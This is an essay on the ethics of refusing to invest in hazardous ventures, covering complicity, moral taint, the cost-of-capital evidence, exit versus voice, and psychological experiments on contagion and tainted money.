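# Moral taint, clean hands and expressive reasons for refusing to fund hazardous ventures

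## Why refusing to invest may change nothing

Some investors refuse to hold shares in a company, or in a whole industry, because of what the business does. Fund managers call a rule against such holdings an exclusion, and they call it divestment when an investor sells existing holdings to comply with one. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2021), in *Exit vs. Voice*, trace responsible investing back at least to 1758, when the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting of the Quakers required its members to give up slaveholding. In 2019, investors put $20.6 billion into funds that explicitly exclude companies they regard as unsustainable, more than ten times the amount a decade earlier.

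Many of the excluded companies are hazardous ventures, meaning businesses whose ordinary activity imposes a serious risk of grave harm on people who have not agreed to bear it. The obvious reason for refusing to invest in such a business is to deprive it of money so that it does less harm. This is a difference-making reason, one whose force depends on what the refusal would change. For most investors and most shares it is a weak reason, so philosophers have looked for reasons of other kinds.

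### Who gets the money

In primary investment, a company receives money by selling investors something new, such as shares in a funding round, a fresh issue of stock or a bond. On the secondary market, investors buy existing shares from their previous owners, and the company receives nothing. Most trading is secondary, as Sandbu (2012) points out in *Stakeholder Duties*, and any money that does pass between the company and someone who bought on the secondary market goes to the investor, as dividends.

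Suppose a university endowment owns $10 million of shares in a company with a market value of $1 trillion. The trustees decide that the company is a hazardous venture and sell. Their stake is one hundred-thousandth of the company, so they quickly find a buyer at very close to the market price. The company has the same cash, staff and plans as before, and its managers may never learn of the sale. If the trustees had declined to buy the shares in the first place, the result would have been much the same, because another investor would have held them.

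Selling stock raises a further problem, which the philosopher Steven Cahn turned into a puzzle in 1987. Gordon and Sadowsky set it out in *Morally Principled Divestiture?*, using the example of the day, companies that invested in South Africa. If it is immoral to own the stock, and immoral to entangle someone else in an immoral action, then selling is immoral too, because it entangles the buyer. Cahn did not assert that owning the stock was wrong; the puzzle is for people who do. It troubles investors who object to ownership itself, because a sale leaves as much ownership as before, but it matters little to investors whose only aim is to reduce harm, since for them the sale is neither good nor bad.

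### Irvine's principles

William Irvine's *The Ethics of Investing* (1987) gave philosophers much of their vocabulary for this problem. Irvine considered three explanations of why buying shares in a bad company might be wrong, and rejected two.

One explanation of why some investments are wrong is the evil-company principle, that it is always wrong to invest in a company engaged in wrongdoing. Sugimoto (2018), in *Ethics in Responsible Investment*, recounts Irvine's counterexample. The XYZ Company uses slave labour to make products that cause horrible deaths. Its president promises to end both the slavery and the deadly products if you buy a certain amount of stock. Buying the stock does not look wrong. Another explanation is the tainted-profits principle, that it is wrong to profit from the wrongdoing of others. Irvine imagined someone who opens a security firm or sells insurance in a neighbourhood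 with many burglaries. That person makes money because of the burglars but does nothing wrong.

Irvine kept the enablement principle, which holds that it is wrong to do something that enables others to do wrong. This fits the common view that investors supply the means. But it also faces the endowment's problem, in two forms that Mildenberger (2019), in *Investing and Intentions in Financial Markets*, calls the "old stock" and "small purchase" objections. Buying old stock gives the company no money, and a small purchase does not move the share price, so it has no indirect effect either. If neither kind of purchase enables anything, the enablement principle gives no reason to object to it.

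Irvine replied to the old-stock objection that demand for existing shares helps to bring about new share issues, from which the company does receive money. This is true, but its importance depends on the size of the effect. In response to the small-purchase objection, he argued that what matters morally is whether this sort of investment would enable others to do wrong if many people made it. In his view, an investor who can see that it would, and buys anyway, does wrong even though the single purchase has no effect.

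The universalising reply does not rely on the individual making a difference, so it needs another explanation of why the hypothetical conduct of many people should bind one person who knows that the others will go on buying. Much also depends on what counts as "this sort of investment". Sandbu objects more specifically that if buying shares is wrong because enough people's buying would finance a company, then buying newly issued shares must be far worse than buying old ones, since new issues bring in cash and later trades merely make those issues a little easier to sell. It would follow that people who bought BP's shares at issue, decades ago, bear more responsibility for the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico than the people who owned BP in 2010, which Sandbu considers absurd. The conclusion seems hard to accept, though a defender of Irvine could say that early buyers are excused because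 they could not have foreseen the spill.

Robert Larmer (1997), in a reply also called *The Ethics of Investing*, argued that Irvine had dropped the evil-company principle too early. The XYZ example works only if the company is still evil when the investor buys, and a company whose president has just renounced slavery in exchange for the investment is arguably not. Larmer also argued that the enablement principle presupposes the evil-company principle it was meant to replace. People often enable wrongdoing without blame, as a road builder does for getaway drivers. On Sugimoto's account of the argument, enabling is objectionable only where evil intent is present, so an investor has to judge the company before the enablement principle can condemn the purchase. This seems right, but it does not help the small investor's case for refusing. She would know which companies to worry about, but not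 what her shares have to do with their conduct.

### What divestment does to the cost of capital

Whether many small sales together affect a company is partly an empirical question, which economists have studied. When investors sell shares for ethical reasons, the price has to fall a little to attract other buyers. At the lower price, those buyers get a higher expected return. The company must offer the same return to raise new money, so its cost of capital rises. A project worth doing when capital costs 8 per cent a year may not be worth doing at 9. Divestment could therefore shrink a dirty company if it raises the cost of capital enough.

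Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimated the rise and found it minute. Their model is a one-period version of the capital asset pricing model, the textbook account in which investors care only about the expected return on their portfolio and its variance. They compare a market where all investors are alike with a market where a fraction γ of wealth belongs to people who will not hold "dirty" stocks at any price. The gap between the cost of capital of dirty and clean companies then widens by approximately

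$$\text{MRP} \times V_D \times \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \times (1-\rho^2)$$

MRP is the market risk premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets. V_D is the dirty companies' share of total market value, which indicates how much stock the remaining investors have to absorb. The fraction γ/(1−γ) is the wealth of those who refuse relative to the wealth of everyone else. The last term weakens the case for divestment the most. It contains ρ, the correlation between returns on clean and dirty stocks. If the two groups rise and fall together, an ordinary investor can swap one for the other with little extra risk, and so needs hardly any discount to do it.

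In Berk and van Binsbergen's 2023 slides, also titled *The Impact of Impact Investing*, the inputs for the United States are a 6 per cent premium, a dirty share of 27 per cent, a correlation of 0.93 and 2 per cent of money in the hands of investors who refuse. With these inputs, the return a company must offer investors rises by 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), for example from 8 per cent to about 8.0044. If socially conscious investors hold around 33 per cent of the money, as the highest estimates suggest, the effect is 10.6 basis points, or roughly a tenth of a percentage point. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that such investors would have to make up more than 80 per cent of the market to have a significant effect.

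The formula also gives a rough estimate of the effect of the endowment's sale. For illustration, assume that the whole market is worth $50 trillion, so that the company is 2 per cent of it, and that the endowment held the company in the same proportion, which implies a portfolio of $500 million. Assume also that the premium is still 6 per cent, and that the company's shares have a correlation of 0.5 with the rest of the market and are twice as volatile. The higher volatility multiplies the effect by four, because volatility enters a fuller version of the formula as a squared ratio. The company's cost of capital then rises by about 0.0004 basis points. If the company raises $10 billion, the endowment's refusal costs it about $360 a year.

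The model is open to doubt because it has a single period, sorts all companies into two bins, and assumes that everyone outside the ethical camp is indifferent to what a company does. But its estimate of the effect would have to be too low by a very large factor for a small investor's divestment to matter, and evidence from real markets also suggests that the effect is small. Berk and van Binsbergen studied what happened to share prices when companies entered or left the FTSE4Good US index, a list of companies with acceptable social and environmental records that the largest social index fund tracks. Joining the index was associated with a price rise of 0.24 per cent, which they could not distinguish statistically from zero.

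Divestment can affect a company through shareholder votes as well as its share price. But it may work against its own purpose here, because it transfers votes from people who cared about the harm to buyers who, on average, probably care less.

### Exit against voice

That last point suggests staying invested and voting. Broccardo and colleagues used a formal model to compare what the economist Albert Hirschman called exit (selling or boycotting) and voice (keeping shares and using votes and engagement to press for change). A company in the model either stays dirty and does harm *h* to the public or pays δ to become clean. Cleaning up benefits society on balance when *h* is greater than δ. Each investor gives the welfare of others some weight λ, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (other people count as much as oneself).

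Suppose that shareholders get a binding vote. A well-diversified shareholder owns so little of the company that clean-up costs her almost nothing. The net benefit to everyone else is large by comparison, so she will vote for it even if λ, the weight she gives to other people's welfare, is very small. Voice therefore produces the best outcome for society if a majority of investors are at all altruistic. If the majority are entirely selfish, voice achieves nothing and exit does better, although exit generally falls short of the best outcome.

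Exit is less likely to succeed because selfish investors buy the shares that others sell. A concerned investor who expects this will divest only if her concern is strong. In the model, nobody divests unless λ*h* exceeds three quarters of δ for the most altruistic investors. Broccardo and colleagues illustrate the difference with DuPont, which in 1984 could have filtered a toxic chemical out of its discharges into the Ohio River for about $350 million but did not. The pollution would cost society about $1,100 million. On those figures, a diversified shareholder with any concern for others should vote for the filters, but divesting would make sense only for someone with a λ of about 0.24 or more, who cares about a stranger's dollar at least roughly a quarter as much as her own. Exit can also lead investors to punish a company for not carrying out a clean-up that would cost more than the harm.

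These results assume a clean, binding vote and that everyone knows how large *h* is. Neither assumption holds in general. Managers and large shareholders influence what reaches the ballot, and people may disagree by orders of magnitude about the harm from a new technology. Dietsch (2019), in *Exit versus voice*, questions the received view that engagement is better than divestment, and Sandberg (2008), in *The Ethics of Investing: Making Money or Making a Difference?*, argues that both are ineffective for an individual investor. Sandberg defends the more radical option of earning as much as possible and giving the proceeds to good causes.

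Broccardo and colleagues say explicitly that their investors are consequentialists, people who decide by results. They note that the Quakers gave up slaves on grounds of duty, which did not lend themselves to economic calculation. The finance research is evidence against the prediction that selling will hurt the company, so it is an objection only to investors who make that prediction.

### When a refusal does make a difference

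The claim that refusing to invest makes no difference is about small sales of widely traded shares, and it gets weaker the less a case resembles this. The clearest exception is refusing to make a large investment in a private funding round.

Suppose a private company needs $1 billion within two months to build a plant, and one investor is ready to supply all of it for 5 per cent of the shares. If she refuses and nobody else is able and willing to fund the plant, it won't be built. If another fund will invest on the same terms the following week, her refusal changes only who owns the shares. Many real cases probably lie between these, with the company having to search longer for a replacement or give up more of its shares, perhaps 6 per cent, for the same money.

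Whether a primary investment makes a difference therefore depends on how easily the company can replace the investor. Berk and van Binsbergen think this is usually easy, because a profitable project has plenty of other willing funders. They think an investor has more impact by funding a valuable project that would otherwise lose money. Sandbu agrees that no single buyer in a large public issue enables the company to do anything, but grants that the first lender to a borrower with no other source of funds does. A very large funding round for an unproven technology, which few investors are rich enough to lead, looks more like that loan than like a purchase on a stock exchange.

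Broccardo and colleagues cite a review which found that divestment has little or no lasting effect on the price of publicly traded shares, but that exit from other kinds of asset can affect valuations and the cost of capital. An investor with enough votes to change a company's policy gives up that influence by divesting.

Even in the standard case, refusing to invest has some effect, though a tiny one. Someone who thinks a venture might kill millions of people could reasonably say that hindering it slightly is worth something. This is a fair objection to the claim that divestment does nothing, but it is a poor basis for a policy of exclusion, because the same investor would almost certainly hinder the venture more by investing and donating a small part of the returns.

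Some companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, are private and raise billions of dollars in rounds with a handful of lead investors. An investor's refusal might matter in those rounds. Other builders belong to very large listed companies whose shares are in almost every index fund, and refusing to buy those shares could hardly make a difference.

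### Reasons that do not wait on the effect

Is there anything left to say to the endowment's trustees, if they accept all of this and still do not want the shares?

Bruce Langtry (2002), in *The Ethics of Shareholding*, argues that even small investors who cannot stop a company's wrongdoing should generally not own its shares. A company's board gets its authority from the shareholders, and Langtry argues that it must get it from each of them, since no subset can confer it alone. The board therefore pursues the broad pattern of the company's conduct on behalf of every shareholder, however small. In general, he holds, it is wrong to let others carry out a series of wrongs on your behalf when you can prevent that without violating their rights. A small investor cannot stop the wrongs, but she can keep them from being done on her behalf, and only by not owning the shares. Writing to the board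 to withhold her consent is not enough, because owning the shares is what gives the board its authority. Langtry allows exceptions for people who would face a very great burden and for those who buy a big enough stake to end the misconduct and intend to do so.

This is an argument from complicity, which is responsibility for another's wrong through contributing to it or taking part in it. Sandbu reaches a similar view using the example of a burglar who pays for his tools by issuing tradable notes, each promising a share of the loot. You buy one cent's worth from an earlier holder, hoping to resell at a profit. You have not enabled any burglary, and you may never see any loot, but Sandbu suspects that you are still "in on the act". The example is persuasive, perhaps because the burglar's business consists entirely of burglary, while a listed company's business is rarely all wrongdoing. The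 weak point in Langtry's version is the authorisation, because a sceptic can refuse to treat shareholders as having given it. Langtry concedes that most people who buy shares have no thought of authorising anyone, but replies that morality should deem them to have done so, as the law deems a person to have agreed to a contract she signed without reading.

If the argument succeeds, complicity does not require making a difference. Moral taint is a stain on a person's or institution's moral standing that comes from a connection to someone else's wrong, and it is supposed to be possible even without complicity. Writers on investment often fail to distinguish the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Money and Finance*, for instance, lists three readings of an investor's "taint": profiting from wrongdoing, helping to cause harm, and expressing support for it. But helping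 to cause harm is complicity on any ordinary understanding, which is more serious than taint.

A woman who inherits money that her grandfather made from shares in an asbestos company, which closed before she was born, is a plain case for separating taint from complicity. She cannot have contributed to what the company did, and its board never acted for her. If she still feels that the money is dirty, and is right to feel it, then the money is tainted even though she is not complicit.

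Other reasons for refusing to invest also don't depend on affecting the company. An investor may want clean hands, so that she is not an agent of wrongdoing, whatever others then do. She may also refuse out of integrity, because holding the shares would betray commitments that make her who she is. Other reasons are expressive: owning a share, or publicly refusing it, may convey a view of the business, whatever its effects. An investor can have one of these reasons without the others. A trustee who sells quietly may have clean hands without having expressed anything to anyone, while a fund that denounces a company but waits for a better price to sell has expressed its disapproval and still owns the shares.

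## What moral taint is and how an investment could carry it

To show that an investment is morally tainted, a critic has to establish that someone has done wrong, that the investor is linked to the wrongdoer, that this link makes the investor's own moral standing worse, and that some response is therefore fitting. The usual candidates are shame, dissociation and atonement, rather than guilt, which is for people who did the wrong themselves.

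Most of the philosophy of taint concerns families and nations, and little concerns shares. In *Feeling Responsible* (2024), Magnus Ferguson describes a high school student called Martha who learns about the atomic bombing of Japan and is horrified. Her parents then tell her that her late grandfather was an engineer on the Manhattan Project, and that as far as they know his work was indispensable. Martha's discomfort persists even though she knows she is not to blame for something that happened long before she was born. She isn't even sure that her grandfather did wrong, because she remembers her teacher's argument that the bombs may have saved lives.

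The third step, the change in moral standing, is the difficult one. Martha plainly has a link to the bombing and feels bad, but that does not show that her standing has changed. People readily feel contaminated by contact with wrongdoers, a reaction psychologists have studied in experiments, and they could be mistaken.

In a 2014 Philosophy Talk radio discussion, *Tainted by the Sins of Our Fathers?*, Larry May, a philosopher who works on shared responsibility, traced the idea of taint to the ancient Greek notion of pollution. His example was Oedipus, who kills his father and sleeps with his mother without knowing who they are. May regards him as tainted but not blameworthy. The example suggests that a person's standing can suffer without any fault. But Oedipus did the killing himself, in ignorance, whereas an investor typically knows what the company does and does none of it herself.

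Øverland (2011) uses the term in an unrelated sense in *Moral taint*, which considers a rescuer who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom has just culpably killed an innocent person. Øverland argues against flipping a coin, because the killer's culpability should count against him even in a situation that has nothing to do with his victim. This taint carries over from a person's own earlier conduct, whereas the taint that worries investors comes from what somebody else did.

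### Appiah's pure case of divestment

Campaigners against apartheid often used the language of pollution. According to *Moral Contamination, Emotion, and the Global Anti-Apartheid Movement* (Manulak, 2024), they presented apartheid as a disease that the rest of the world had to isolate. In *Racism and Moral Pollution*, Kwame Anthony Appiah (1991) asked whether this way of thinking could justify selling shares even if the sale did no good.

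Appiah imagined an institution that owns shares in a company whose equipment the South African government uses to maintain apartheid. Ferguson (2022), in *On Responsibility for Others’ Harm*, quotes the three conditions that make the case "pure". First, selling the shares would not convince anyone who does not already think apartheid wrong, so it would add no political or economic pressure. Second, it would make no relevant difference in South Africa, because other people would buy the shares and other suppliers could provide equally good equipment at about the same cost. Third, keeping the shares would give the institution no useful influence over the company, even through a threat to sell. Appiah did not think most real divestments were like this. The conditions remove every reason that depends on making a difference, so that one can see whether any other reason is left.

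The endowment that sold $10 million of shares in a trillion-dollar company nearly meets the last two conditions. The first condition is more artificial, since a university that announces a sale will usually prompt somebody to think about it.

Appiah finds that only taint remains. According to the summary in *Feeling Responsible*, he thinks taint affects an agent's moral integrity as other people see it, and he treats removing it as a symbolic act, not an obligation. The institution therefore has a reason to sell but does no wrong by keeping the shares. But if taint concerns how an agent appears to others, an investor who holds shares through an anonymous company seems to have much less to worry about than one who publishes her holdings. That is awkward for anyone who thinks the secret investor's position is at least as bad.

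Ferguson doubts that the case is free of complicity, because the investors' money supports the company and because they profit from it. The objection about support seems misplaced if they bought their shares on the secondary market. The objection about profit is more serious, because these investors collect dividends from the sale of equipment for enforcing apartheid, whereas Martha gained nothing from the bombing.

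### Taint by choice and taint by circumstance

Ferguson cites Marina Oshana and Larry May as holding a stronger view than Appiah's, that the investor in the pure case is morally obliged to sell.

Oshana's *Moral Taint* (2006) describes taint as damage to a person's moral psyche. It calls into question whether their conception of themselves is authentic, so it can exist even where nobody else's opinion matters. Taint can come from associations a person has chosen or from circumstances such as their heritage. Taint from chosen associations is easier to explain, because someone who joins a group arguably accepts some liability for what it does. Oshana also defends the idea of circumstantial taint, although it looks like a penalty for bad luck, and thinks it is fitting for the tainted person to feel shame and to atone, even if they have shown neither carelessness nor ill will.

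Atonement of this kind can be modest. Ferguson describes Lucy Winters Durkin, a real counterpart to Martha, whose father was an engineer on the Manhattan Project. After living in Japan for three years, she came to feel obligated to go to Hiroshima, though nobody would have blamed her for staying away, and she took her family to the memorial there.

How can a person be responsible for something she could not avoid? Part of Oshana's answer, according to *Feeling Responsible*, is that people are responsible for refusing to examine themselves and their attitude to their community. This is plausible, because the refusal would be Martha's own. But Oshana also holds that some inherited taint creates a sphere of responsibility in which none of the standard criteria need apply. This is much harder to accept, because if no criteria apply, a sceptic cannot tell a real case from an imagined one.

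May sorts taint by what the person could do about the association. A person may be tainted by an association whether or not she is aware of it, by one from which she could distance herself, or by one she could end, although ending it would make no difference in the world. May thinks that taint brings responsibilities only where the person could distance herself or leave, and that these are responsibilities for how she responds to what her associates have done. The small shareholder fits the third category almost perfectly, because she can quickly sell her shares but would do so without affecting the company.

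Hudson (1993), in *Collective Responsibility and Moral Vegetarianism*, applied May's idea to a consumer with much the same problem. Hudson imagines spending three dollars on a basket of chicken wings every other week. Hudson assumes factory farming is wrong, but the industry is far too large to respond to so small an expense, so the purchase causes no further suffering. Taint still offers a way to object to it. May had drawn on the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who distinguished moral guilt for what one has done from metaphysical guilt, which is about who one is. Hudson argues that a person who belongs to the group whose buying sustains factory farming is tainted by what the group does unless she dissociates herself from it, regardless of what her own purchases cause.

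Since this taint does not amount to wrongdoing, Hudson concludes that removing it is at best morally desirable, meaning better than merely permissible but still optional. Hudson's practical rule is to ask oneself sincerely whether one has done what could reasonably be expected to keep one's distance from the harm.

Hudson and Appiah seem to have the stronger argument about obligation. If an investor can become tainted without doing anything wrong, it is hard to see why remaining tainted should be wrong in itself. To show that the investor has an obligation, May and Oshana need a further fault, such as indifference to what the company does. Many small shareholders probably are indifferent, but one who has thought hard about the company and kept the shares for a good reason is not.

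### Shame or regret

May and Oshana agree that shame is the right feeling. May said on Philosophy Talk that he became interested in the subject as a teenager, when he felt ashamed of his country's conduct in Vietnam. His book *Sharing Responsibility* (1992) has a chapter on metaphysical guilt and moral taint. Oakberg (2016) shares May's concerns but proposes an alternative to shame in *There Should Not Be Shame in Sharing Responsibility*. The dissertation *Moral Emotion and Moral Understanding* (1998) treats guilt, shame and regret as different taints with different remedies: punishment expiates guilt, moral growth answers shame, and a person deals with regret by making past sorrows part of her plans for the future.

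*Feeling Responsible* proposes that Martha feels "social-regret", an idea that builds on the philosopher Bernard Williams's agent-regret. Williams described a lorry driver who hits a child through no fault of his own. Anyone who hears of the accident can regret it, but the driver feels a special kind of regret because he was driving, and being faultless does not remove it. Martha is somewhere between the driver and a stranger. She did nothing, but she is closer to the harm in her case than a stranger would be. In a typical case of social-regret, a person knows that a harm has occurred, that it is attributable to someone else, and that she is connected with that person.

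*Feeling Responsible* gives several reasons for preferring regret to shame. Martha does not think she has fallen short of any standard, and she does not expect others to shun her. Shame tends to make people withdraw, while regret makes them look into what happened and what their connection to it means. The language of guilt and shame also provokes denial, because it implies fault and regret does not. Senator Thad Cochran would not sponsor a resolution apologising for the US Senate's past failure to pass laws against lynching, and explained that he deplored and regretted the lynchings but was not culpable.

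The philosopher Daniel Jacobson raises a different objection. He holds that all regret concerns one's own errors, so what onlookers feel is dismay. This is partly a dispute about words, but if Jacobson is right, the example of Williams's lorry driver gives Martha less support, because her feeling is not related to the driver's.

Social-regret is also a modest basis for refusing an investment. *Feeling Responsible* treats it as a reason to investigate, and says it is not even a reliable sign that the person has a duty to make amends. And it fits many investors badly. The article contrasts a cocaine buyer with an athlete whose teammates turn out to be doping. Social-regret is the wrong feeling for the buyer, because violence in the drug trade is a predictable result of her desires and behaviour. It suits the athlete, because being in a team doesn't involve cheating.

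A person who buys shares in a bank and later learns that some of its staff laundered money is like the athlete. Someone who knowingly buys shares in a hazardous venture is more like the buyer of cocaine, because the danger comes from the same ordinary business that earns her return. If she regretted the danger as something her associates had done, she would be judging herself too leniently.

### Which part of a share forms the link

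A critic of a hazardous venture has to show that the venture does something wrong before asking whether its shareholders are linked to that wrong. Imposing a serious risk on people who have not agreed to it can be wrong even if the harm never comes, just as a drunk driver does wrong on a night when nobody gets hurt. A venture could therefore taint its shareholders before it has hurt anybody. But if its benefits justify the risk, there is no wrong to taint them. People who disagree about how dangerous the venture is will therefore disagree about whether its shareholders are tainted.

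A share connects its owner to the company in several ways. Writers on taint emphasise that she chose the connection. Choice matters because it makes some other link worse, but it does not seem to be a link in its own right. A journalist who chooses to spend years studying an arms dealer is not tainted by doing so. An heir who receives shares on Monday and sells them on Friday has the same legal rights in between as someone who chose the company, but it would be odd to think as badly of the heir.

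The investor's claim on profit is a more natural candidate for taint. In the *Philosophy Talk* discussion, May imagined that one of the hosts had inherited a watch that the host's grandfather stole from May's grandfather. The host did not steal anything, but the theft might still put his title to the watch in doubt. An investor's title to a dividend from a dangerous business could be doubtful in the same way.

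It is less clear what the owner of tainted profits ought to do. Parr (2016), in *The Moral Taintedness of Benefiting from Injustice*, considers someone who buys a circus ticket with money that a thief embezzled and put into her account without her knowledge. The political philosopher Daniel Butt holds that she owes the victim compensation, up to the smaller of her benefit and the victim's loss. He reasons that someone who condemns an injustice but won't help reverse its effects because she gained from it undermines her own condemnation. On this view, an endowment that had received $300,000 in dividends from a company that did $50 million of damage would be liable for at most $300,000.

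Parr objects that Butt's view is unfair to other victims. Suppose the thief robs two people of equal sums, passes on the first victim's money, and spends the second's on wine. It seems arbitrary to give the first victim priority merely because of where the money went. Parr's alternative, the Moral Taintedness Account, takes into account the cause and degree of each victim's harm, but not whether the victim suffered the particular injustice that produced the benefit.

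If either of them is right, tainted profit is mainly a reason to give money away. An investor could act on that reason by keeping her shares and giving the dividends to people whom the company, or perhaps a similar one, has harmed. Tainted profit gives her little reason to sell, and even less to refuse a share that has never paid a dividend.

A vote does more to make the owner answerable, but it suggests complicity rather than taint. Anyone who accepts the argument from authorisation in *The Ethics of Shareholding* already has a reason to sell without appealing to taint, and anyone who rejects it will probably regard one vote in a billion as a formality. If the vote carried the taint, owners of non-voting shares would also escape it, but it is hard to believe that an investor could remove the taint by swapping voting shares for non-voting ones.

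The remaining possibility is the shareholder's stake in the company's success. She gains when the company's plans succeed and loses when they fail, whether or not she ever receives a dividend or casts a vote. If the company makes its money by putting strangers in danger, she is better off when it avoids being stopped or penalized. This stake seems to be the best candidate for a link that taints her without making her complicit. It requires no contribution from her and gives her no authority, but it aligns her interests with the wrongdoer's and against those of the people at risk.

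It also explains why Irvine's security firm is innocent. The firm has no stake in the success of any burglary. It keeps its customers by preventing burglaries, and an insurer loses money each time one succeeds, whereas a person who owns a share of the loot benefits from the burglary's success.

The difficulty with this link is that it extends to many people besides investors. Employees with bonuses, suppliers with a single large customer and towns that depend on one factory all have a stake in a company's success, often a much bigger one than a small shareholder has. A defender could accept that they are tainted too, and add that most of them have a better excuse, since they cannot give up their stake in a minute at no cost, as a shareholder can.

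### What the investor knows and wants

Having a stake in something is different from wanting it. Mildenberger separates the objective taint of an investment, which depends on whether the investor benefits from, enables or is complicit in wrongdoing, from its subjective taint, which depends on her state of mind. He takes the levels of subjective taint from the law on accomplices, and illustrates them with an investor in a company that dumps nuclear waste in the sea:

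- She wants the waste in the sea, and wants her money to contribute to putting it there.
- She does not want the dumping for its own sake, but it increases her dividends, and she means to support it by investing.
- She does not intend to help, but foresees that her investment will help.
- She helps without foreseeing it.

Most legal systems convict people of aiding and abetting only if they meant to give support, as the first two investors do, though some also convict people who knew they were helping. Mildenberger considers the investor's state of mind mainly because the objective link between investor and wrongdoing is often weak. A shareholder with a tiny stake hardly assists anyone, but there is more to hold against her if she is also reckless or wants the dumping to continue.

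All four levels are levels of assistance, so they miss an investor who has read the finance research and concluded that her $5,000 helps nobody. She neither intends to help nor foresees that she will, and so she appears to be subjectively clean because she knows some economics. Mildenberger can partly resist this conclusion, because he accepts Irvine's replies to the old-stock and small-purchase objections and thinks that investors sometimes affect companies. A simpler repair is to ask what she hopes for. If she checks the share price each morning and is glad that the regulator has dropped its case against the dumping, something is wrong with her attitude, whatever she believes about her influence.

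In Mildenberger's most interesting case, the company does nothing wrong. A technology company with a clean record announces that it may start making innovative weapons. A large institution expects huge dividends from weapons, so it buys a significant number of the company's shares, expressly to signal its support for the plan. The company then decides against making weapons, and the institution never earns anything from them. Mildenberger still thinks it would be strange to call the investment completely clean.

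That seems right if selling the weapons would have been wrong. But the institution is not tainted in the way Martha is, because nobody else did anything wrong that could have tainted it. Its own fault was to try to encourage a wrong for money, which is a fault even though it failed, like an unsuccessful attempt to bribe someone. The case therefore supports the claim that an investor's intentions matter even when they come to nothing, but not the claim that a company's wrong can taint its shareholders.

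Good intentions do not seem to have the same power to clean a bad investment. Mildenberger mentions someone who buys tobacco shares hoping to help cure lung cancer. Unless the company is about to change its business completely, this hope is mistaken, and it would be odd to call the investment ethical because of it.

### Is taint only complicity under another name?

A sceptic can pose a dilemma. If the link consists in helping the company, taking part in what it does or authorising it, then the investor is complicit, and calling her tainted adds nothing. Otherwise she has done nothing wrong, and it is unclear why she should do anything about the link, since any unease she may feel is not a reason to sell.

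The more broadly complicity is defined, the fewer cases there are in which taint matters. Some philosophers think that a person can take part in another's wrong only by causally contributing to it. On that view, someone who owns a few second-hand shares is hardly ever complicit, so if anything is wrong with her owning them, it must be something other than complicity. On the broader views of Langtry and Sandbu, she is often complicit, and taint would matter only in unusual cases.

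To show that taint is separate from complicity, its defender needs a case without complicity, such as that of the woman who inherited her grandfather's asbestos money. Suppose she inherited $100,000 from him and also won $100,000 in a lottery. Many people would say she has some reason to treat the two sums differently, for example by giving some of her grandfather's money to former asbestos workers who are ill, and complicity cannot explain why she has that reason.

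The sceptic could answer that her reason is a duty to compensate, of the sort that Butt and Parr discuss, and that there is no need to talk of stains. This is a good answer about the money, but it does not cover Martha, who gained nothing. In Martha's case, the defender has to rely on the comparison with Williams's lorry driver. Most people would think worse of the driver if he felt only what a passer-by would feel, even though he was not at fault, so fault is not the only thing that can change which response is fitting. But the driver did hit the child. The argument is weakest in its claim that a relationship can change the fitting response as causation does in his case, and a sceptic who denies this is not making any obvious mistake.

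An investor deciding whether to buy also needs to know why she should avoid becoming tainted. The most promising answer is that people have some reason not to form a connection if they can see that it would make shame or regret fitting. Suppose a gangster offers a gardener a well-paid job mowing his lawn. The work would contribute nothing to the gangster's crimes, and someone else would do it if the gardener refused. The gardener might still reasonably turn the job down because he does not want his living to depend on the crimes being profitable.

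This argument risks being circular. If the gardener should refuse because he would be ashamed, and the shame would be fitting only because he should have refused, the argument explains nothing. The defender needs an independent reason why the shame is fitting, and the obvious candidate is the gardener's stake in success. A sceptic may still think that an interest is morally harmless if the gardener never acts on it. The defender would reply that people do judge each other by what they stand to gain from. They would think it distasteful to hold a bet that pays out if a bridge collapses, even if the holder has no way of weakening the bridge.

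On this account, taint is a real reason not to invest, distinct from complicity, but a weak one. A weak reason is enough to justify refusing an ordinary share, since leaving out one company among thousands costs a diversified investor very little. It would not be enough if the company made up a large part of the market, or if a stake in the venture's success tainted nearly every portfolio. Nor would it be enough for a shareholder with the votes to make the venture safer, since she has a much stronger reason to keep her shares than taint gives her to sell them.

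## What experiments show about taint and investors' motives

Much of the case for taint rests on reactions to examples. The asbestos inheritance seems different from the lottery win, and the gardener seems right to turn down the gangster's job. Psychologists have studied similar reactions in the laboratory, and economists have tested what investors will pay for when their purchase changes nothing.

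### Cockroaches, shirts and contagion

The American psychologists Paul Rozin and Carol Nemeroff did much of the early work. In *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains* (1986), written with Linda Millman, they reported that people found a drink less desirable after a dead, sterilised cockroach had briefly touched it, and a laundered shirt less desirable if somebody they disliked had worn it. In a 1994 paper, Nemeroff and Rozin asked Americans about contact with the belongings of various people, including villains, and what would make that contact acceptable. When people objected to the owner's character, washing was often not enough.

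The sterilised cockroach could not make anyone ill, and a clean shirt carries no trace of its last owner's vices. Rozin and Nemeroff call this way of thinking the law of contagion, a term from the anthropology of magic for the idea that things that have once touched continue to influence each other. The reaction can occur without any wrongdoing, as it does with the cockroach.

### Dirty money

Moral taint can make money less appealing, even though one dollar buys as much as another. Jennifer Stellar and Robb Willer tested this with a raffle, which Nicholson describes in *Money Is Valued Differently Depending on How It's Earned*. Participants could fill out up to 70 tickets for a $50 prize. The researchers told one group that the retailer Target had provided the money, and told the other that it came from Wal-Mart, adding information about a lawsuit against the company. People were less keen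 to win the Wal-Mart money.

According to The Stanford Daily's *Study shows morality affects perception of money*, participants who imagined spending the tainted $50 on a basket of goods also judged it to be worth much less than the others did. Stellar and Willer then tested the Wal-Mart story on 140 people online, aged 18 to 68, to get a more diverse sample than students. The estimates of purchasing power are the strangest part of the result, because Wal-Mart's money buys the same groceries as any other money, even if someone could reasonably decline it.

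Medical Xpress (2016) reported a larger set of eight experiments by Arber Tasimi and Susan Gelman, with more than 1,000 participants. They asked people how much they wanted money described in one of five ways. People wanted stolen money less, and were more likely to turn it down or give it away. Three of the experiments provided evidence against the explanation that people feared getting into trouble. People also disliked physically dirty notes, such as ones with snot on them, but they seemed to care most about how somebody had obtained the money.

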